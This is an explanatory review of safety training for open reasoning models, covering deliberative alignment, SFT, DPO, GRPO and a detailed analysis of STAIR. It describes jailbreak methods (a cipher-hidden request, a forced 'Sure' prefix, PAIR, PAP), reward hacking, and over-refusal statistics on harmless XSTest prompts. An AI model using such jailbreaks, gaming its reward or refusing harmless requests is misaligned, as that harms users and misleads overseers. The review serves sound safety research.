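# Reinforcement learning and preference optimization in open safety reasoning training

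## Supervised safety traces, preference training and reinforcement learning

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes a long step-by-step reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Safety training aims to make a model decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. In a reasoning model, it can also shape the trace, so that the model considers whether a request is harmful before responding. Developers do this by imitation, where the model learns to reproduce example traces, or by feedback, where it learns from comparisons or scores of different responses. Open research groups have mostly relied on imitation. Some have added feedback since early 2025, but it is still unclear whether this makes models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests without weakening their reasoning.

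### Deliberative alignment and its open versions

Much of this work follows the approach in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes two stages of safety training for the company's o-series models. The process starts from a model trained for reasoning and helpfulness without any safety data.

In the first, supervised stage, OpenAI takes prompts sorted by safety category and places the text of the matching safety policy in front of each one. A model then writes a trace that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, the judge, is also given the policy and filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to reason from the policy without being shown it. In one published sample from o1, the user has hidden a request for untraceable payments in a simple letter-substitution cipher.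 In its trace, the model decodes the message, works through the policy on illicit behaviour and decides to refuse.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model responds to safety prompts, the judge scores the responses against the policy, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Neither stage needs people to write or label responses. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around safety training) better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

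Most open versions copied only the supervised stage:

- Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, trained on 40,000 responses from a 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, keeping a prompt only if an automatic safety classifier passed all five responses sampled for it.
- Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, cut 41,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, each written with a safety policy in view, down to the 1,000 that best combined top marks from GPT-4o with variety.
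- Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, trained on 15,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, which they had instructed to refuse explicitly whenever its reasoning turned up a clear risk.

Cost explains much of the choice. Wang and colleagues object that OpenAI's method depends on proprietary data and an expensive pipeline, whereas training an 8-billion-parameter model on STAR-1 takes 45 minutes on eight A5000 graphics cards. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues mention preference training and reinforcement learning as possible extensions of their dataset.

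### Imitation

All three recipes use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses token by token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the example response (trace and answer together) and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, meaning the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

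so each step raises the probability of the next token in the example, given the tokens before it. The loss gives every token the same weight. A sentence on which the refusal depends counts for no more than filler of the same length, and the model never trains on a response of its own that went wrong.

That is a real limitation, because there is evidence that small differences in a trace can decide the outcome. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave a distilled R1 model a prompt asking for help with identity theft, fixed the first sentence of its trace, and had it complete the rest 15 times. When the trace opened with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might commit the crime, the answers averaged 0.98 on a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. When it opened by noting that someone was asking how to commit the crime, the average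 was 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model distilled from the same teacher, which suggests that both models learned the association by imitating the teacher.

The quality of the examples also matters, even when they resemble good reasoning. Zhang, Loye and colleagues' *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that supervised training on safe DeepSeek-R1 responses did not significantly improve safety until the researchers addressed five risky patterns in the data. Short or template-based traces then worked about as well as long ones, so a gain from safety traces is weak evidence that the model is deliberating in any rich sense.

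### Preference training

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. For safety, the better response might spot the harmful purpose and decline, and the worse one might comply. The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives a response a numerical score $r(x,y)$, so that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They then train the policy to maximise

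$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model after SFT. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the penalty applies. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, so without the penalty a policy can drift toward text that scores well without being good. The penalty also helps keep responses varied.

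Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

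The normalising term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). Let $y_w$ be the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$. The loss is then

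$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l))\big)\Big].$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both values of $s_\theta$ are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability towards the preferred response, relative to the reference model. The pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

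DPO is almost as simple to run as SFT because its preference pairs are fixed in advance and training requires no new sampling. Unlike SFT, it trains on examples of what to avoid. But standard DPO compares whole responses, and a long rejected trace may contain a single bad step among many sound ones. Step-level DPO, which STAIR applies to safety, compares two alternative next steps that follow the same partial response.

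### Reinforcement learning with groups of responses

In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on responses that it generates during training, known as rollouts. Policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from each rollout's reward to get its advantage $A$, then adjust the parameters in the direction $A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

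Proximal policy optimization, long the standard algorithm, estimates the baseline with a second trained network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and most of the open safety work that uses reinforcement learning, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for each prompt and compares them with one another. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward $\bar{r}$, divided by the standard deviation $d$ of the group's rewards:

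$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}.$$

Suppose the policy answers one harmful prompt eight times, and a judge gives reward 1 to the two safe answers and 0 to the six unsafe ones. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each safe answer gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each unsafe answer gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update makes the two safe traces more likely and the six unsafe ones less likely, and the two groups have equal total weight.

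*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO give extra weight to prompts on which the rollouts nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. If four of eight answers are safe, the advantages are $+1$ for the safe answers and $-1$ for the unsafe ones, but if only one is safe, its advantage is about $+2.65$. If all eight rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The later Beacon work addresses this problem for models whose answers are uniformly unsafe.

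The full objective has two brakes. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of rollout $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Clipping removes the incentive to change a rollout's probability by more than a set factor in one round, and the KL penalty limits drift over the whole run. For the reasoning stages of R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question and used a very small KL coefficient of 0.001.

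### Why safety is harder to reward than mathematics

The GRPO formula does not depend on the source of the reward. A rule-based reward is computed from fixed checks, such as a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. It did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without doing the task any better.

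A response to a harmful prompt can't be checked against a single correct answer, because a short refusal, a refusal with an explanation, and a reply that leaves out the dangerous part and helps with the rest are all acceptable. Developers therefore need a judge that can interpret the response. Many use a safety guard, a classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe, and convert the label into a reward of 1 or 0. Jiang and colleagues compared four automatic judges with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Llama Guard did best, agreeing with the humans on 88.2% of responses, while a search for standard refusal phrases agreed on 70.2%. An error rate of about 12% may be tolerable in an evaluation, but it is more worrying in reinforcement learning because the algorithm reinforces responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

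If the training set contains only harmful prompts, a policy that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" earns the maximum reward, even with a perfect judge of harm. It scores as well as a policy with good judgement, so the natural result is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. TARS, an open reinforcement learning recipe, is designed partly to prevent this collapse into refusal.

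One remedy is to mix in harmless prompts and reward useful answers to them. Another is to change the reward on harmful prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI revised deliberative alignment for GPT-5. One reward model scores safety and another scores helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. Unsafe content scores zero however useful it is. A bare refusal also scores low because it is unhelpful, but a refusal that offers a safe alternative can score well. In a comparison of two otherwise matched models, the new reward improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and kept it about the same on openly malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale.

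Developers also disagree about whether to judge the reasoning trace as well as the answer. OpenAI gives its two reward models for GPT-5 only the prompt and the final answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the trace should be judged too, since it can contain harmful detail even when the answer is a refusal. They also argue that one coarse score for trace and answer together invites reward hacking, so they split the reward into four parts that assess whether the trace assesses the risk, the whole response is free of malicious content, the trace and answer agree, and the answer is useful.

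### DeepSeek-R1's own safety stage

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 for safety with reinforcement learning, at a scale that few open projects could match. It assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled safe or unsafe under its guidelines, and trained a reward model to distinguish the two. This safety reward model evaluates the entire response, including the reasoning trace. A separate helpfulness model, trained on 66,000 preference pairs, evaluates only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

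The second reinforcement learning stage of R1 ran for 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the model trained on tasks with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

The smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 had none of this. They are Qwen and Llama models trained by SFT alone on about 800,000 samples from R1, and Yamaguchi and colleagues note that no safety-specific training is documented for them. SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 all start from these distilled models, so some of the three recipes' safety gains come from restoring behaviour that distillation did not carry over.

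### The measures

The same benchmarks recur throughout this literature. Four test safety and four test reasoning.

| Benchmark | Contents | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests for automated attacks on a model, with a fine-tuned judge | Share of attacks that succeed (lower is better) |
| StrongREJECT | 313 malicious prompts, used plain or wrapped in jailbreaks | Varies in direction |
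| WildJailbreak | Jailbreak prompts that language models wrote, using tactics from real conversations | Share of safe responses, or of successful attacks |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts, many of which look risky, and 200 unsafe ones | Refusal or compliance on each set |
| AIME | Competition mathematics; the 2024 set has 30 problems | Accuracy |
| MATH500 | 500 school and competition mathematics problems | Accuracy |
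| GPQA | Very hard multiple-choice science questions; the Diamond set has 198 | Accuracy |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | Accuracy |

Papers differ on whether a higher or lower StrongREJECT score is better. OpenAI reports a "goodness" score and Jiang and colleagues report the percentage of safe responses, so higher is better in both. Other papers report harmful responses, so lower is better. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, for example, use a compliance score from 0 to 1 that also reflects how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. The difference is easy to miss when the figures look similar, as with the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, which scores 36.4% under the first convention and 0.44 under the second.

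Results from different papers may not be comparable. Jiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on StrongREJECT, with Llama Guard as judge and no randomness in sampling. Jiang and colleagues found 42.8% of responses safe, while Wang and colleagues found 68.4%. This 26-point gap on an unmodified model is larger than many of the gains reported for new recipes, so the useful comparisons are within a single paper.

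In the *SafeChain* results, full-size R1 gave safe responses to 84.7% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 19.2% to 55.3% for the distilled models. Some of that difference must come from size, since R1 is far larger. R1 lost this advantage on WildJailbreak, where it scored 62.8% and the 70-billion-parameter distilled model scored 67.2%. DeepSeek's safety stage may have helped R1 respond safely to plain harmful requests, but R1 remained vulnerable to disguised ones.

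### The safety tax and over-refusal

Safety training can damage the reasoning that makes these models useful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this concern to 2021 work on an "alignment tax", which predates reasoning models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the reasoning-model version in *Safety Tax*. They ran SFT on s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, for five epochs with 1,000 safety examples. Training on long traces from SafeChain reduced harmful answers from 60.4% to 30.8%, but it also reduced average accuracy on AIME, GPQA and MATH500 from 63.4% to 56.3%. Training on short fixed traces followed by flat refusals reduced harmful answers to 0.8% and average accuracy to 32.5%. This erased the entire accuracy gain from reasoning training, since the Qwen model from which s1.1 was built scored 40.8%.

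Sun and colleagues define the tax as $\max(0,\ J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta))$, where $J_r$ is average performance on reasoning tasks and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the parameters before and after safety training. They also show that when a model trains on safety and reasoning together, the safety part of a single update lowers reasoning performance by approximately $-\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_s$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. Reasoning performance therefore falls only when the two gradients conflict. SAVeR² removes the conflicting component of the safety gradient before the update.

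Researchers disagree about how large the tax is in practice. Jiang and colleagues concluded that SafeChain preserved reasoning, but Huang and colleagues expressly contradict this. The most likely explanation for the disagreement, which Huang and colleagues suggest, is that traces close to a model's own style do less damage. SafeChain's traces came from a distilled R1 model, and when Huang and colleagues applied them to another distilled R1 model, GPQA accuracy dropped by only a point. Harmful answers also fell less in that case, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

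STAR-1 achieves a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that average safety across five distilled models rose by 40 points while reasoning fell by 1.1. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 45.4% to 93.3% on safety and lost 3.0 points on reasoning, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points on reasoning. Such small changes in reasoning mean little, since a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test. After results like these, a preference or reinforcement learning stage has little room to improve plain safety scores or reduce the average loss in reasoning.

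Over-refusal leaves much more room for improvement. After RealSafe-R1 training, the 7-billion-parameter model fully refused 88.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 8.4%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 4.8% to 18.8%. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase on safe inputs slight, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for the smaller models. Wang and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem and tried to reduce it with more supervised data. They had GPT-4o write harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones in STAR-1, collected DeepSeek-R1's traces and answers, and added up to 915 of these examples to the training set. Across two models, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models did not refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

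## STAIR's tree search and step-level preference training

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was an early open attempt to train safety reasoning by more than imitation. Researchers at Tsinghua University and four partner institutions released it in February 2025. It starts from ordinary chat models, teaches them to reason in short labelled steps, and then trains them on preferences between alternative steps. The preferences come from the model's own ratings of its answers, so this part of the training needs no human labels.

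The recipe responds to a weakness in ordinary refusal training. A model that has learned to begin refusals with an apology can fail once a jailbreak steers it past that opening. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained with standard DPO refuses to explain how to build a bot that automates hate speech, but complies when the prompt presents the bot as part of a debate-class game and asks for a reply that starts with "Sure, I'm happy to help". The STAIR model first analyses what such a bot would do, notes that it could spread hate speech, and declines.

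### A warm start in labelled steps

STAIR uses two base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. Prompting them to think step by step does not make them safer. With such a prompt, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly, but its StrongREJECT score fell from 0.405 to 0.379 (higher is better throughout this section).

For the warm start, the researchers took 10,000 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset, and 10,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with rated responses. GPT-4o wrote a structured response to each. The first step analyses the request and plans the rest, later steps carry out the plan, and a final block gives the answer. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to switch to assessing the risk if a step revealed one, and then to refuse concisely. They removed badly formatted responses and unsafe answers, leaving just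 under 20,000 examples, and ran SFT on them for three epochs.

Each step has a title and sits between special markers. The next stage requires these markers because they define where one step ends and where the search can branch.

### Searching over reasoning steps

The second stage uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of partial solutions and values each one by the results of the completions that pass through it. In STAIR's version, called Safety-Informed MCTS, the root is the prompt and every other node is one reasoning step or a final answer. The search repeats four operations:

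1. It walks down from the prompt, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches a node with no children.
2. If it has visited that node before and the node is not a final answer, the model samples four possible next steps and the search picks one at random.
3. The model continues from there to a final answer, which completes a rollout.
4. The model rates the answer, and the search adds the resulting reward to the running average of every node on the path.

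The choice in the first operation has to balance steps that have worked well against steps that the search has barely tried. STAIR uses a standard rule that gives each child $i$ the score

$$v_i + 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_i}{n_i}}$$

and picks the child that scores highest. Here $v_i$ is the child's average reward so far, $n_i$ counts the visits to the child and $N_i$ counts the visits to its parent. The constant 1.5 sets how strongly the search favours steps it has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited a parent 20 times. One child has an average reward of 1.6 over 12 visits and another has 0.9 over 3 visits. Their scores are about 2.35 and 2.40, so the search tries the second child again despite its lower average.

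The search budget is 200 iterations per prompt. By the end, a step's value estimates how well responses turn out when the model takes that step. This estimate comes only from the model's ratings of final answers, because the model does not rate the steps themselves.

The ratings come from two prompts, which the published version of *STAIR* reproduces. The first has the model score an answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The second has it label the answer safe or unsafe, with the instruction that any answer to a harmful question is unsafe unless it directly refuses. The researchers rescale these ratings into a helpfulness score $H$ and a safety score $S$, each ranging from $-1$ to $1$.

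### Combining helpfulness and safety

The search needs a single reward $R(H,S)$. Adding the two scores would not work well, because a very helpful answer that is slightly unsafe could beat a safe answer of little use. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead require three properties:

- **Safety as priority.** Every safe answer ($S>0$) gets a higher reward than every unsafe answer ($S<0$).
- **Dual monotonicity of helpfulness.** More helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one, since useful detail makes a harmful answer worse.
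- **Degeneration to a single objective.** There is a constant $C_1$ such that, when $S$ is fixed at $C_1$, differences in reward equal differences in $H$. There is also a constant $C_2$ such that, when $H$ is fixed at $C_2$, differences in reward equal differences in $S$. The search then behaves like ordinary MCTS when only one of the two scores varies.

Their theorem assumes that $R$ is twice differentiable and that its slope in $H$ depends only on $S$, so that $\partial R/\partial H = F(S)$ for some continuous function $F$. Under those assumptions, the rewards with the second and third properties are exactly those of the form

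$$R(H,S) = S + F(S)\,(H - C_2) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $F(0)=0$, $F(C_1)=1$ with $C_1 \neq 0$, and $F(S)$ always has the same sign as $S$.

Integrating the slope gives $R = F(S)\,H + G(S)$ for some function $G$. Fixing $S$ at $C_1$ makes differences in reward equal $F(C_1)$ times differences in $H$, so $F(C_1)$ must be 1. Fixing $H$ at $C_2$ makes the reward $C_2F(S) + G(S)$, which must equal $S$ plus a constant, so $G(S) = S - C_2F(S) + c$. The second property gives the sign condition on $F$, and continuity then implies $F(0)=0$.

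STAIR takes the simple choice $F(S)=S$, with $C_1=1$, $C_2=-1$ and $c=0$, which gives

$$R = S\cdot H + 2S.$$

This formula satisfies the first property, although the theorem does not guarantee it. The reward equals $S(H+2)$, and $H+2$ is never below 1, so the reward always has the same sign as $S$. Other constants can violate the property. With $C_2 = 0.5$, the reward would be $S(H+0.5)$, and a safe answer with $H=-1$ would score below an equally unhelpful unsafe one.

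Three invented answers to one harmful prompt show how the formula works:

| Answer | $H$ | $S$ | $R = S\cdot H + 2S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful instructions | 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.32 |
| Bare refusal | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.16 |

Helpfulness alone would put the harmful instructions first. The combined reward puts them last and prefers the more useful of the two refusals.

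In practice the reward is cruder than it looks in the table. The model gives only two safety labels, so $S$ is presumably always 1 or $-1$, and the reward reduces to $H+2$ for a safe answer and $-(H+2)$ for an unsafe one. This may partly explain why the exact formula seems not to matter much. The published version compares four forms of the reward in a single small round on 2,000 prompts, and their StrongREJECT scores are all between 0.663 and 0.675.

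The preference for explained refusals also has little support in the data. STAIR's researchers wanted harmful requests to get a clear refusal of at most one sentence. They also sometimes override the model's own ratings of refusals with a rule based on the word "sorry" and the response's length. OpenAI's later safe-completion training, by contrast, rewards a refusal for offering useful alternatives.

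### From search trees to preference pairs

After the search ends, STAIR pairs sibling steps, which are alternative continuations of the same earlier steps. It keeps a pair only if the two steps' values differ by more than a first threshold and the better step's value exceeds a second, because the better of two bad steps is a poor example to learn from. The researchers adjust both thresholds to get the amount of data they want.

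Write $s_i$ for the steps so far, $z^w$ for the better next step and $z^l$ for the worse one. The step-level DPO loss on the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^w \mid x, s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^w \mid x, s_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^l \mid x, s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^l \mid x, s_i)}\right).$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss with the earlier steps moved into the context, so training does not lower the probability of the sound steps before a bad one. *SafeBranch* (2026), which applies a similar idea to embodied agents, argues that such pairs isolate the choice that determines safety.

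STAIR adds an SFT loss with a weight of 0.2 to keep the model from losing the step format. The whole process runs for three rounds, and in each new round the newly trained model searches a fresh set of prompts, rates its own answers and trains on the resulting pairs. Each round uses 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 general ones. Jailbreak prompts appear only in the second round (1,000) and the third (2,000). The same trees supply training data for a process reward model, which STAIR uses to guide search at inference.

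STAIR requires a moderate amount of compute. According to the published version, building one tree takes about 15 seconds on average, and the full recipe takes 30 hours on eight A800 graphics cards. Each usable pair takes about 0.47 seconds to produce, compared with 0.40 seconds when the model rates whole responses without a tree.

### Results on Llama and Qwen

The StrongREJECT figures below are averages over two jailbreaks, PAIR and PAP-Misrepresentation. PAIR uses an attacking model to rewrite a harmful request until the target model complies, and PAP-Misrepresentation uses a persuasion technique. WildChat measures the refusal rate on 219 highly toxic prompts from real conversations. AlpacaEval measures the win rate against GPT-4 on general instructions. InfoFlow tests privacy judgement by measuring the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of when sharing information is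 appropriate. SACPO, a two-step form of DPO designed to balance safety against helpfulness, was the strongest baseline on StrongREJECT.

| Model and stage | StrongREJECT | WildChat | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | InfoFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.405 | 47.9% | 85.6% | 25.6% | 0.423 |
| Llama, SACPO | 0.726 | 58.5% | 86.5% | 20.4% | 0.050 |
| Llama, STAIR warm start | 0.654 | 50.7% | 86.1% | 31.2% | 0.788 |
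| Llama, round 1 | 0.696 | 58.0% | 86.8% | 34.5% | 0.800 |
| Llama, round 2 | 0.797 | 69.0% | 87.3% | 36.2% | 0.770 |
| Llama, round 3 | 0.880 | 69.9% | 87.6% | 38.7% | 0.740 |
| Qwen, base | 0.381 | 47.5% | 87.5% | 20.1% | 0.722 |
| Qwen, SACPO | 0.558 | 60.3% | 85.2% | 17.0% | 0.621 |
| Qwen, STAIR warm start | 0.736 | 62.6% | 84.6% | 20.3% | 0.822 |
| Qwen, round 1 | 0.761 | 65.2% | 84.8% | 23.3% | 0.824 |
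| Qwen, round 2 | 0.814 | 67.9% | 86.1% | 24.9% | 0.865 |
| Qwen, round 3 | 0.849 | 80.6% | 85.8% | 26.3% | 0.764 |

The warm start and the preference rounds both contribute, in proportions that depend on the model. On StrongREJECT, the warm start accounts for about half of Llama's gain and about three quarters of Qwen's. The preference rounds contribute more on WildChat, where they account for 19 of Llama's 22 points and 18 of Qwen's 33. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the warm start lowered Llama's refusal rate from 88.0% to 85.5%, and the preference rounds then raised it to 99.0%.

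General ability held up well on these tests, whereas SFT on the ordinary chat-style data reduced Llama's GSM8K accuracy to 72.0% and its AlpacaEval win rate to 9.2%. The comparison somewhat favors STAIR, because its warm start also benefits from 20,000 worked responses by GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval figures should also be read with some caution, because the published version's additional tables give lower numbers for the same Llama stages (30.0% after the warm start and 36.0% after round three) without explaining the difference. Both sets show the same upward trend.

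InfoFlow is the exception. Llama's score peaks in round one and Qwen's in round two, and both then fall but stay above the base models' scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute SACPO's very low InfoFlow scores partly to over-refusal of harmless questions about privacy. The decline in STAIR's later rounds could likewise be an early sign of over-refusal. Qwen's sharpest drop comes in round three, when its refusal rate on WildChat also rises by almost 13 points.

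### Separating the causes

The main results change several things at once. The ablations, all on Llama, help to separate them:

| Training after the warm start | StrongREJECT | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.654 | 31.2% |
| One round, SFT on whole responses | 0.622 | 28.1% |
| One round, DPO on whole responses | 0.666 | 32.9% |
| One round, step-level DPO | 0.696 | 34.5% |
| Step-level DPO on first-round data, three times as many epochs | 0.675 | 37.3% |
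| Step-level DPO on all prompts in one round | 0.734 | 37.0% |
| Step-level DPO in three rounds | 0.880 | 38.7% |

The three one-round runs at the top use the same search trees and the same number of training examples. More SFT on the best responses the search had found made the model slightly less safe. DPO on whole responses scored 0.044 higher than SFT, and DPO on single steps scored another 0.029 higher. The second difference is small and the paper gives only one figure for each condition, so this is at best suggestive evidence that comparing steps works better than comparing whole responses.

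Running the search in several rounds matters far more. Searching all the prompts in one round gives 0.734, while spreading them over three rounds gives 0.880. Training longer on the first round's pairs does not help, and does worse on StrongREJECT than a single pass. The benefit therefore seems to come from new data that the improved model generates. STAIR is closer to reinforcement learning than standard DPO is, because the policy keeps training on its own recent responses, though it refreshes them only three times.

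The jailbreak prompts complicate this interpretation. Llama gained 0.042 in round one, 0.102 in round two and 0.083 in round three, so the larger gains began when jailbreaks were added to the training data. The run on all prompts is a partial control because it includes the jailbreaks. It beats the first round by only 0.039, so adding them can't by itself explain most of the improvement. But jailbreaks may be more useful to a model that has already had a round of training and can find good responses to them. A three-round run without jailbreak prompts would settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

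Another baseline, Self-Rewarding, shows that repeated preference training is not enough by itself. Like STAIR, it trains with DPO for three rounds on the model's own ratings, but without the reasoning format or tree search. On Llama, it refused 99.0% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the same as STAIR, but scored only 0.463 on StrongREJECT. The reasoning steps seem to matter much more for disguised requests than for plain ones.

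### A supervised-only version of deliberative alignment

The paper also reproduces the supervised stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment on two open 8-billion-parameter reasoning models, OpenO1-LLaMA-8B and a distilled R1 model. The researchers used o1-preview to draft policies for seven categories of harm, organised them by hand and added a general policy. Following OpenAI's procedure, they then trained each model on its own policy-guided responses that ended in a refusal.

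The distilled R1 model improved on plain harmful requests. Its StrongREJECT score without a jailbreak rose from 0.555 to 0.976, and its refusal rate on unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 26% to 78%. Its GSM8K accuracy stayed at about 91%. But it was weaker against the PAIR and PAP jailbreaks, scoring 0.576 and 0.590, compared with 0.792 and 0.968 for STAIR's Llama model. OpenO1 scored lower on both, at 0.378 and 0.440.

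Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: the models' limited reasoning ability, the lack of more complex training data, and the absence of a reinforcement learning stage. Their experiment can't distinguish between these. It also compares models with very different starting points, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 88% of the unsafe XSTest prompts before any of this training. Comparing how much each model improved is fairer. Averaged over the two jailbreaks, the distilled R1 model gained 0.254 from supervised training, and Llama gained 0.248 from STAIR's warm start. By that measure, the reproduction is about as effective as STAIR's own supervised stage, but it lacks the later rounds.

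Later evidence favours the explanation based on data. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a supervised-only version of deliberative alignment from about 80,000 prompts, including many jailbreaks and many harmless requests written to resemble them. Llama Guard classified as safe 84.7% of the model's responses to PAIR prompts, which were taken from an attack on GPT-4o-mini, and 95.5% of its responses to PAP prompts. The figures for STAIR's Llama model in the same study were 68.4% and 94.3%. The supervised model had the advantage of training on prompts from both attack methods, so this is not a clean test of generalisation. Still, it shows that supervised training on suitable examples can make a model resist such attacks without any reinforcement learning.

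### Over-refusal in later tests

STAIR's own evaluation barely measures over-refusal. It uses only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, on which a model that refused everything would score 100%.

Cao and colleagues also ran the publicly released STAIR models on the safe half. The Llama version answered 64.0% of the safe prompts, down from 93.6% for the base model. Its average across three over-refusal tests was 77.0%, down from 93.3%. STAIR's Qwen model scored similarly low, at 58.4%, but they compared it with a newer Qwen base model, so that drop is harder to interpret.

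*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025), a study of another jailbreak defence, reports much better results for STAIR. It compared several defences on harmless tasks and found that STAIR had the lowest refusal rates, at 5.9% and 6.3% on its two models, and the highest win rates. This is compatible with the XSTest finding if these tasks were mostly ordinary instructions, which rarely sound dangerous. Many XSTest questions do, such as how to "kill" a computer process. STAIR probably causes few problems in everyday use but many on requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful.

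The training data is a likely reason. Half of it was safety prompts, which GPT-4o had filtered to keep only the truly harmful ones, and the other half was general instructions. Neither half targets harmless requests that sound harmful, so the model could do well by treating alarming language as a sign of harm. The rating prompts do not correct for this, since a refusal of a harmless question can still count as safe and loses reward only through its low helpfulness score.

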